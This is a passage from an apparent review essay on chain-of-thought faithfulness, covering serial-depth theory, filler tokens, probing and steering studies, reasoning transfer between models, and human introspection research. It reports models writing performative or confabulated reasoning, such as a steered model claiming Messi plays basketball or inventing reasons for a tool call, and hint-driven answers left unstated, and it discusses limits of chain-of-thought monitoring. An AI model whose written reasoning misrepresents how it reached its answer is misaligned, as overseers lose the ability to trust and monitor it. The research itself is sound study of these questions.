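Computer scientists have a theoretical reason to expect models to depend on their written steps when a problem is hard. A model can get a result from its top layer (the 24th in gpt-oss-20b, the 40th in Qwen3-14B) back to the bottom only by writing it down, so a calculation too long for one forward pass has to go through written tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the limit on a single pass the opaque serial depth. They count operations with at most two inputs each, so adding 1,024 numbers takes ten sequential steps, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one sum remains. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for the Gemma 4 model that Scalena and colleagues tested. These operations are elementary, so one written step such as "17 × 4 = 68" may take many of them.

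Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the argument in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They considered transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without written steps, these networks can't tell whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. If they can write *T* tokens before answering, they can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can solve.

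In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the network looks up the two values it needs, either in the question or in its own text, and can then use all its layers again. For the string of 0s and 1s, it can write "even" or "odd" after each digit, so each step requires only the last word it wrote and the next digit.

The researchers also trained small networks to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Most got about 20% right without written steps, which is no better than guessing, but they did well with steps. Networks that saw the same intermediate results during training but couldn't write them down did worse than those that could, so the extra training information doesn't fully explain the benefit.

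The theorem has several limits:

- It concerns inputs that grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed. It doesn't say how long a problem has to be before a particular model fails.
- It shows that suitable networks exist, possibly a different one for each input length, and not that training would find them.
- If precision can grow with the length of the input, the claim that the shuffling problem requires written steps depends on an unproved assumption in complexity theory.
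- A few steps may not be enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds more.

In practice, what counts as hard keeps changing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But models have learned to do more within a similar depth. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B gets 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right with no written steps. If that model writes out a long multiplication, the serial-depth argument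 gives little reason to think it needed to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites such advances as a reason to doubt that developers can keep relying on the chain of thought to monitor models.

Even when a model must write something down, the argument doesn't show that the text means what it appears to mean. The tokens in Li and colleagues' proof are outputs of logic gates, which few readers would recognise as reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* admits that a model could in principle use words with completely different meanings from ours, but argues that pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

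### Meaningless text that helps

Dots are an extreme case of text without meaning. Based on their theorem, Li and colleagues think dots didn't help the models in early experiments because dots carry no intermediate results back to the bottom layer. But many newer models benefit from such filler. In the tests in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer mathematics problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when filler, such as a sequence of numbers, came before the answer.

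*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a larger effect in DeepSeek V3. One task was to follow a chain of equations, such as finding 3*y* − 79 when *y* = 2*x* − 21 and *x* = 51. Filler raised the model's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%.

The researchers could read intermediate values, such as *y*, from the model's activations at the dots. They then copied the activations at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different *y*. This moved the first problem's answer from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. So the model was using the dots' positions to calculate, although the dots themselves, as text, contained no information about the problem.

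This is compatible with the limit on depth, because filler gives a network more positions to work in parallel but doesn't return finished results to the bottom layer. Brauer and colleagues found that, with filler, the intermediate values appeared from lower to higher layers in the same order as in a single pass without it, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote real steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) shows that filler can match a chain of thought on certain tasks, but those tasks suited parallel work and the small networks needed special training.

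Extra room for calculation doesn't fully explain the gains from filler either. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the kind of filler. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when they blocked the filler positions from drawing on the question, so it did not come from extra work on that particular problem. They also tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences about which filler to write, but neither that nor training on examples produced a benefit that lasted into testing.

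Filler makes simple deletion tests harder to interpret. Deleting the dots from DeepSeek's prompt would change many of its answers, so those answers depend on text that contains no reasons. Zaman and Srivastava used a test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. That edit removes most of the extra positions along with the reasons, so a fairer test would use filler as long as the original reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler couldn't match ordinary reasoning, so the content of the steps, or at least the information they carry forward, presumably accounts for much of the benefit.

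### Dependence on what the steps mean

Li and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which models still benefited from worked examples with incorrect reasoning steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the meaning of the steps matters little, because the examples may teach a model to write steps, and it can then write correct ones and use them.

Training can also remove ordinary meaning from the written steps. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) has models reason in abstract tokens instead of human language. A model's answer could depend entirely on a sequence of these tokens, even though a reader would find no premises in it.

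To separate the two kinds of dependence in ordinary text, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, begin with the meaning. For each step, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to derive it. They then measure how much the earlier text helps to predict what the model writes next, and divide the total into two parts:

D = D₁ + D₂

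D₂ is the information that comes from the supporting steps, and D₁ is the further information that comes from the rest of the earlier text. In the bottle example, "Taking away 150 leaves 258" needs only the question and the sentence that says there were 408 bottles. If the wording of the first sentence also affected whether the model wrote 258, even with the 408 in place, that influence would count towards D₁. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the share D₁/D.

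Models tended to be less certain of an answer when more of its dependence was of the unfaithful kind. Unfaithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model relies on the steps that support its answer.

One can also test for meaning by predicting the *new* answer. If someone changes the 68 in the first sentence of the bottle example to 78 and lets the model continue, a model that uses the number as a number should arrive at 268. The model in the Huhulian example partly passes this test, because it went on to calculate 20% of 30%, although its final choice made little sense. Scalena and colleagues' corruption test is less specific, since it counts any change of answer.

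When Brauer and colleagues swapped the activations at the dots in the equation problems, the answer changed in 35% of cases, but it changed to the answer implied by the swapped values in only 6%. Most of the changes came from spoiling the calculation, and corrupted text could change answers in the same way.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

A premise should work no matter who supplies it. The novice chick sexer, for example, can reason from the fact that the bead is round even if a colleague reports it by phone. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Reasoning that Travels*, giving four weaker language models chains of thought written by three stronger ones. On AIME problems, the weaker models scored between 16% and 46% with their own reasoning, while the stronger ones scored between 70% and 84%. When given a stronger model's complete chain of thought, the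 weaker models nearly matched that model's accuracy.

A different model could use the text, which is evidence against a private code. But a weaker model might only be copying an answer already stated in the text. To test this, the researchers divided each chain of thought into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. At each point, the reading model either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning itself.

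On AIME, when readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. When they could continue, 88% came before the text stated it. The 88% overstates how much the text helped, since the readers could have solved some of these problems alone, but partial chains of thought did raise their accuracy.

Results differed on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, 64% of the first correct immediate answers came before the text stated the answer, and readers relied more on their own knowledge. On logic puzzles with multi-part solutions, readers who had to answer at once had seen an average of 83% of the parts when they first got the whole puzzle right, compared with 38% for those who could continue.

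The AIME result also suggests a more ordinary explanation of the commitment boundary. If a model reads its own text as the weaker models read someone else's, the boundary will often be the sentence where it first writes the answer, as in the bottle example, and the forced answer would be copied from that sentence. Stopping the model after sentence 3 can't show how it came to write 258 there, which is what the premise reading needs to explain.

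Cheng and colleagues' experiment can't show that the stronger model reasoned from its written steps either, because it tests only the model that reads them. Someone can guess an answer and then write a proof that helps another person solve the problem. Successful transfer shows that the text contains usable support for the answer, but the stronger model may have reached the answer some other way.

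### Why dependence isn't enough

On the premise reading, a chain of thought must have contributed to the answer. If the model would have produced 258 in the same way whatever it had written, it can't have derived 258 from that text.

An edit can fail to detect that a model reasons from its written steps. A model that loses a step may have another sufficient reason for its answer, or it may go back to the question and work the step out again. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence against the view that the steps are premises, but doesn't refute it. These edits also can't test explanations written after the answer, which require evidence from inside the model.

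Dependence isn't sufficient, because an answer can depend on a text without being derived from it. The text may give the model room to calculate, as dots do. The model may copy an answer stated in the text, or a strange number there may cause an error. Even a sentence that supports the answer can affect it by some route other than inference, as when the fingerprint report reminded the juror of a film.

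A correctly predicted change rules out most of these possibilities. If researchers changed the 68 to many different numbers, and the model's total and final answer changed by exactly the right amount each time, the numbers would serve as premises in the ordinary sense, though Boghossian would still ask whether the model took them to support the total. But this would show only that the model uses the number once it is written. To find out how the model got from 17 × 4 to 68, researchers would have to look inside the forward pass, because there is no written step between the two to edit.

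## Experiments that read or change the answer inside the model

When researchers stop a model partway through its reasoning and ask for an answer, they can't tell whether it had already settled on that answer or worked it out when asked, because it has to run again to respond. If the model had settled on an answer in advance, that answer would be in its activations before it wrote any reasoning. Attribution graphs could in principle reveal it, but probes need far fewer resources, so researchers can apply them to thousands of questions. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. Some researchers therefore follow probing with steering, where they change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

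### A direction from no to yes

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for pre-committed answers in five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a statement fits clues about an ordering, an action is socially acceptable, or a sentence about sports is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at that final colon.

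At each layer, an activation is a long list of numbers. To build a difference-of-means probe, the researchers took 500 training questions, sorted them by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the lists in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

**w** = **μ**(yes) − **μ**(no)

The result is a direction from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no, **w** would be (2, −1). A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its activation and **w**. An activation of (4, 1) would score 0.76, and one of (1, 3) would score −0.14.

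AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well such scores separate the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Task | AUC across the five models | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
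| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

On most tasks, the probe could predict the answer before the model had written a word. It did worst on logical deduction, where written steps helped most on average, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while they write. This is plausible but fits the figures only loosely. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the answers were much easier to predict in advance. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction (24 points), yet its answers on that task were easier to predict than any other model's. A model can evidently favour an answer before it starts writing and still benefit from writing out its steps.

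A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checks for this by training the same probe on random labels, which it can get right only by memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), six probes seemed to find the colours of objects in models' activations, but control probes did as well or better, because a few common colours make up most of the answers. Cox and colleagues' probe can memorise very little, since it consists of two averages, and they tested it on 500 new questions. Even so, a successful probe is limited evidence about causes, as Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses, because the model may not use the information the probe finds.

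### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. At every token it wrote, they replaced its activation **x** in one layer with

**x** + α**w**

where a positive α pushes towards yes, a negative one towards no, and a larger number pushes harder.

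Any large enough disturbance can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses between two options will change its answer about half the time. The researchers therefore also pushed the models the same distance in random directions at right angles to **w**. These random pushes changed some answers, at a rate that tended to level off near 50%, but pushes along **w** changed more answers. The difference was clearest in the largest model of each family, because random pushes affected those models less.

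They then examined what the steered models had written. GPT-5-mini judged whether each rationale contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

The table covers only steered answers that were wrong, so none of the reasoning given for them should be sound, because a valid argument from true premises can't have a false conclusion.

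In one question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and correctly answered no. When steered with α at 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered yes. This is confabulation, because the answer would be reasonable if the premise were true. Unlike the juror who was persuaded by the defendant's tattoos but cited real fingerprints, the model cited something false.

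In one example of non-entailment, from a question about a fruit stand, the steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues had the judge classify a random 200 of these rationales again, and it gave the same label both times in 81.5% of cases. Its original labels for the 200 included 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation takes intact reasoning, since the model has to pick a falsehood that supports the new answer. That seems right about the Messi example. But more than half of the sample were hallucinations, which are both false and illogical, so a good deal of the steering must have damaged the models. Hallucination also became more common as the steering got stronger.

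The push could have produced the Messi answer in two ways. It may have fixed the answer, leaving the model to write a premise that fitted. Or it may have made the model more likely to write "basketball player", and the answer then followed from that, much as hints can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it. In the second case, the model would have used its premise, even though the premise was false. Cox and colleagues cite non-entailment as evidence against this second route, because there the answer changed although the written premises still supported the old one. But that doesn't show which route the model took in the confabulated cases. They also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, and they acknowledge that the push may have acted directly on the last few words.

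### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

For each model and task, Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers and replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The two exceptions were on sports questions, where 52% of answers changed for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for the smallest Qwen model.

GPT-5 then altered each rationale slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. This changed 52–78% of the answers about anachronisms and 10–54% on the other tasks. GPT-5 had instructions not to state the implied answer, so the models can't have been following a stated answer, as *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds models tend to do when given a finished chain of thought.

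On anachronisms, the models hardly ever needed their own reasoning but often followed bad reasoning supplied by someone else. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed in advance but "held defeasibly". People's non-inferential judgements are often like this. John in the tie shop stopped calling ties green indoors once he knew about the lights, though he had never inferred their colour. Similarly, a model may drop an answer that the text contradicts without having based that answer on the text. The replacement test shows that these models can draw a conclusion from written premises, but not that they did so the first time, when their own premises agreed with an answer they could have given anyway.

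The removal test can show that a model didn't need its rationale to reach an answer, but not that it had the answer beforehand. On logical deduction, removing the reasoning changed none of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's 50 answers, yet the probe found little sign of those answers in advance, with an AUC of only 0.69. The probe may have missed them, or the model may have worked them out when it reached the words "So the best answer is:", with the help of worked examples in the prompt that still contained their reasoning.

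### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models trained to reason at length: DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

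- An attention probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far, with learned weights that favour the informative ones.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or said that it couldn't tell.

A probe applied to one token at a time was 32% accurate on R1's MMLU answers, compared with 88% for the attention probe, so the answer isn't equally readable at every token. An attention probe trained on random labels was 28% accurate, about what guessing would give.

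On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise. For R1, the average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so GPT-OSS's text lagged somewhat behind the probe even on the hard questions.

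They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal this. One example is a question about what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

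The measure compares slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe stayed thirty points ahead of the monitor throughout. R1's 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that the text revealed everything the probe could find. The monitor was also told to say it couldn't tell unless the text clearly favoured an option, and this instruction must account for part of the gap on MMLU. The probes were trained only on MMLU, which might have made them worse on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answers need no training and gave almost the same figures for R1 (0.505 and 0.010).

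Model size had a similar effect to question difficulty. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU questions on four smaller versions of R1. With the smallest, at 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Its starting accuracy was higher with the versions of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which differed little from one another, and highest with the full model. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that reasoning changed a larger model's answers less often. Larger models may remember some answers that smaller ones have to reason out.

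Some of R1's hesitation on MMLU was genuine. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark each step where R1 backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. The monitor marked 2.0% of steps in the 215 responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other 307. In one example, a question about Python, R1 first favoured an answer that is right for Python 2. The probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 noted that the question specified Python 3.

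The abstract's claim that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. The link is also hard to find in individual steps. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as likely soon after a jump in the probe's confidence, but not on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the turns seemed to come before the jumps. "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but weak evidence that it changed its mind at that moment.

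### A leaning or a decision

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they reason. But an early encoding that predicts the answer may be only a leaning, which the reasoning could still reverse.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed Qwen3-32B and a smaller model on twelve tasks. In one, the model had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes' accuracy stayed at 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%, so on this task they found no answer before the model had worked through the steps. On general knowledge questions, the probes did find an early signal, which Xu and colleagues call a coarse gist, but it was less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning.

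Running a model repeatedly on the same prompt is another way to test whether it has already decided. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, ran four reasoning models ten times per prompt on choices such as whether to refuse a request. Depending on the model and the type of choice, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both outcomes. In one case, the model would comply 70% of the time after opening with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to", so it can hardly have decided before it began. Probes could still predict the more likely outcome with 64–91% accuracy, so they may be detecting something closer to a probability than to a choice.

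Kortukov and colleagues conclude from agreement across all ten runs that the model had effectively decided before reasoning, but the runs would also agree if the reasoning reliably led to the same answer. For example, a model that correctly works out 17 × 24 in writing will get 408 every time.

A probe used during the reasoning may also pick up whatever the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the token just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second, trained to find the final answer at the same position, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. They found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on MMLU. There, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned, and was readable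 before the text had referred to any option. When that model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted that wrong answer about 80% of the time and the correct one about 11%, so it wasn't just solving the questions itself. Han and colleagues can't say why the pattern reversed, because the model, the task and the type of probe all changed. Their objection applies less to Cox and colleagues' probes, because the colon where those probes read the model comes well before it names its answer.

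Information can also remain readable after the model has rejected it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions. At the end of the reasoning, their probes could recover the hinted option from the activations of a Qwen and a Gemma model with over 86% accuracy, and accuracy was high even when the model hadn't followed the hint. Another probe, more relevant to pre-commitment, could predict before any reasoning whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, about as well as GPT-5-nano could tell afterwards from the whole text. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model weighed the question afresh in writing, though it doesn't show that the switch was inevitable.

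### What the direction represents

Cox and colleagues think their probes find general concepts, such as implausibility, that determine the answer when active in a particular question. They doubt that a model has a feature for something as specific as "it is implausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw". When they translated the probes' directions into words, some of the closest matches were general concepts, such as "impossible" for questions about anachronisms.

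In one of the paper's examples, a man at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. If the probe detects a sense that this is impossible, it has found a judgement about the sentence and not just a feature of the question, and the model only has to state it to answer. But the probe doesn't show how the model reached that judgement. The model may have learned that iPhones and the Second World War don't go together, as a chicken sexer learns what a male chick looks like. Or it may have retrieved two dates and compared them without writing either down, much as Haiku reached "visual disturbances" by way of preeclampsia. The probe would give the same reading in both cases. A pre-committed answer therefore counts against the view that the model derived it from the written steps, but doesn't rule out that the model derived it from steps it didn't write down.

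### Steering models that reason at length

The steering evidence so far comes from models with at most nine billion parameters, none trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe scored above 0.9 only on the anachronisms task. Even on that task, steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models may depend more on what they write.

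Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a program that looks something up. Before any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether the steering was toward or away from a tool call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. Qwen was easier to steer when it reasoned first than when it didn't, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning protected the decision.

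In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, it replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning was that the user might want the song, the available function was the volume control, and so the correct action was to set the volume to 100. When steering made Qwen call a tool on this test, the two judge models usually agreed that Qwen had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

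So steering can work on reasoning models, though none of these studies steered one as large as R1. Deciding whether a suitable tool exists is also closer to recognition than to calculation. Like Cox and colleagues, these researchers kept steering while the model wrote.

### Knowing an answer and then proving it

A model that leans towards an answer before reasoning towards it may still be reasoning legitimately, just as a mathematician can be sure of a theorem before she has a genuine proof of it. Cox and colleagues themselves argue that, with limited computing time, it would be wasteful for a model to rederive from scratch what it already believes. If the model makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, it may even do better to keep its first answer than to follow the mistake.

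The comparison is fair up to a point. A proof can also become the basis of a belief that someone already held, as the fingerprints eventually did for the juror. But this requires that the proof could have made a difference, as it could for the mathematician, who will worry if the proof fails.

Some of the models' reasoning meets that standard. R1 changed its answer to the Python question when its reasoning turned up a problem, and misleading reasoning overturned most of the small models' answers about anachronisms. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, a model's immediate answer matched its usual answer after reasoning on only 67% of questions. The "New World Order" response is harder to defend. R1 may have been checking its answer when it went through the options three times, but it wrote that it needed to recall the term, as if it didn't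 have the answer yet.

A mathematician who can't find a proof should become less sure of the result, but the steered model invented the premise that Messi is a basketball player to support its answer. The researchers steered it throughout, however, so it had no chance to drop the answer they were forcing on it. A fairer experiment would steer the model towards an answer only before it starts to reason, and then test whether the true premises it writes can return it to its original answer. Cox and colleagues suggest a step in that direction for future work, which is to stop steering just before the model states its answer.

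## What people and models can report about their own skills

Probes can find signs of an answer in a model's activations before the model writes any reasoning. Most users can't inspect activations, so they can only ask the model how it got its answer. Psychologists have spent decades checking the replies people give to the same question.

### Reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a mock consumer survey in which interviewers asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Position also affected choices in a survey of 378 people who compared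 four different nightgowns.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. On average, memorising a related pair raised the frequency of the target word (in this case, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

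*Stranger than Fiction* discusses the stocking replies as confabulation, which means answering a question without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this position consider what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories of behaviour they share with everyone around them, and don't look inward at all. If so, an outsider should give much the same answers.

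Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application. The researchers varied five factors, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then rated how much each factor had influenced them. Observers who hadn't read the application predicted how such factors would influence a judgement. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

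| Judgement | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The participants correctly reported what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but so did the observers (.98). Both groups made much the same errors about the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers can say from a general description.

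In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed volunteers two photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. They may have been describing what they liked about the face in front of them, but they presented it as the reason for their earlier choice.

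### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978. In their abstract, available on PhilArchive, they object that Nisbett and Wilson used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and made their argument impossible to refute. The last complaint is understandable, because Nisbett and Wilson attribute even correct reports to theories that happen to fit. But they also compared participants with observers, and that comparison could have refuted their argument if participants had been more accurate.

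The job application figures have a statistical weakness, since each correlation rests on five factors, averaged over all the participants. Nobody judged the applicant both with and without the spilled coffee, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the spill influenced any particular woman, or whether the women it influenced most were aware of its effect.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They grant that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that something other than position may have influenced them more. The position effect is also less consistent than the stocking study suggests. According to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, later studies have found that people sometimes prefer items at the edge of a display and sometimes avoid them.

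*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking case tests the wrong thing, because introspection is about the decision process, and position is a cause of that process rather than part of it. If a shopper examines the last pair and picks it because it feels sheer, sheerness is her reason, even though position may have made her more likely to think the pair sheer. Her report would then be true but incomplete, like a chain of thought influenced by a hint. This seems right about reasons, but the practical problem remains, because no amount of asking would have revealed the position effect, and sheerness can't explain why she preferred one of four identical pairs.

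Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's accounts of why they think, feel and act as they do, but thought people know better than observers what they are attending to, feeling and planning. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that sceptics often overlook the second point.

People can report accurately even on why they made a choice. In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*) had people choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then say how they had chosen. The researchers fitted computational models to each person's choices and compared the results with the reports. Accuracy varied a lot, but people were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. People deliberately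 weigh rent and size, which may be why they can report their effect better than that of an item's position on a table. Different people also weigh them differently, so an observer couldn't use a shared theory of how people choose homes to work out how much a particular person cares about size.

### Practice, instruction and thinking aloud

A skill can improve while the ability to describe it stays the same. In 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent had people run a computer simulation of a sugar factory, setting the number of workers each turn to try to keep output at a target. Output depended on both the number of workers and the previous turn's output, so the pattern was hard to work out. Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction made them better at answering the questions, but it improved their control only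 if they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked.

This comes close to a human version of the competence reading. But the people who had practised may have known things that the questions didn't ask about. Someone can remember what worked in many particular situations without knowing the general rule.

Nisbett and Wilson cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and add that people also tell more than they can know. Putting knowledge into words can also interfere with it. *Thinking about thinking* describes experiments in which people who had tried to describe a face in detail became markedly worse at recognising it.

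The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the value of a report depends on when and how someone gives it. A person who works out 17 × 24 aloud will say "340" and "68" because she is already holding those numbers in mind, so saying them adds little to the task. If someone asks her about it an hour later, she has to remember. If they ask why she split 24 into 20 and 4, she may start to theorise. Ericsson and Simon therefore trusted thinking aloud more than recall, and descriptions of what is in mind more than explanations of it. The shoppers had to explain a choice after making it, which is the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trusted least.

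Thinking aloud reveals little about a practised skill, though, because it captures only what a person attends to. A veteran chick sexer might look at a bird and say only "male".

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

Researchers can apply Nisbett and Wilson's test to language models by using a second model as the observer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies to prompts, such as the second character, without writing the replies first. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%).

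Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also make self-prediction a limited kind of self-knowledge. A person can find out what she would say by saying it silently, but she doesn't learn from this why she thought of Fuji.

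The advantage disappeared when the question was about influence. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another problem. A model may predict itself better than a very different model can simply because nothing else resembles it as closely. They compared 21 open models, some of them almost identical, without training any of them to report on themselves. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they calculated a model's preference from the probabilities it assigns:

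preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

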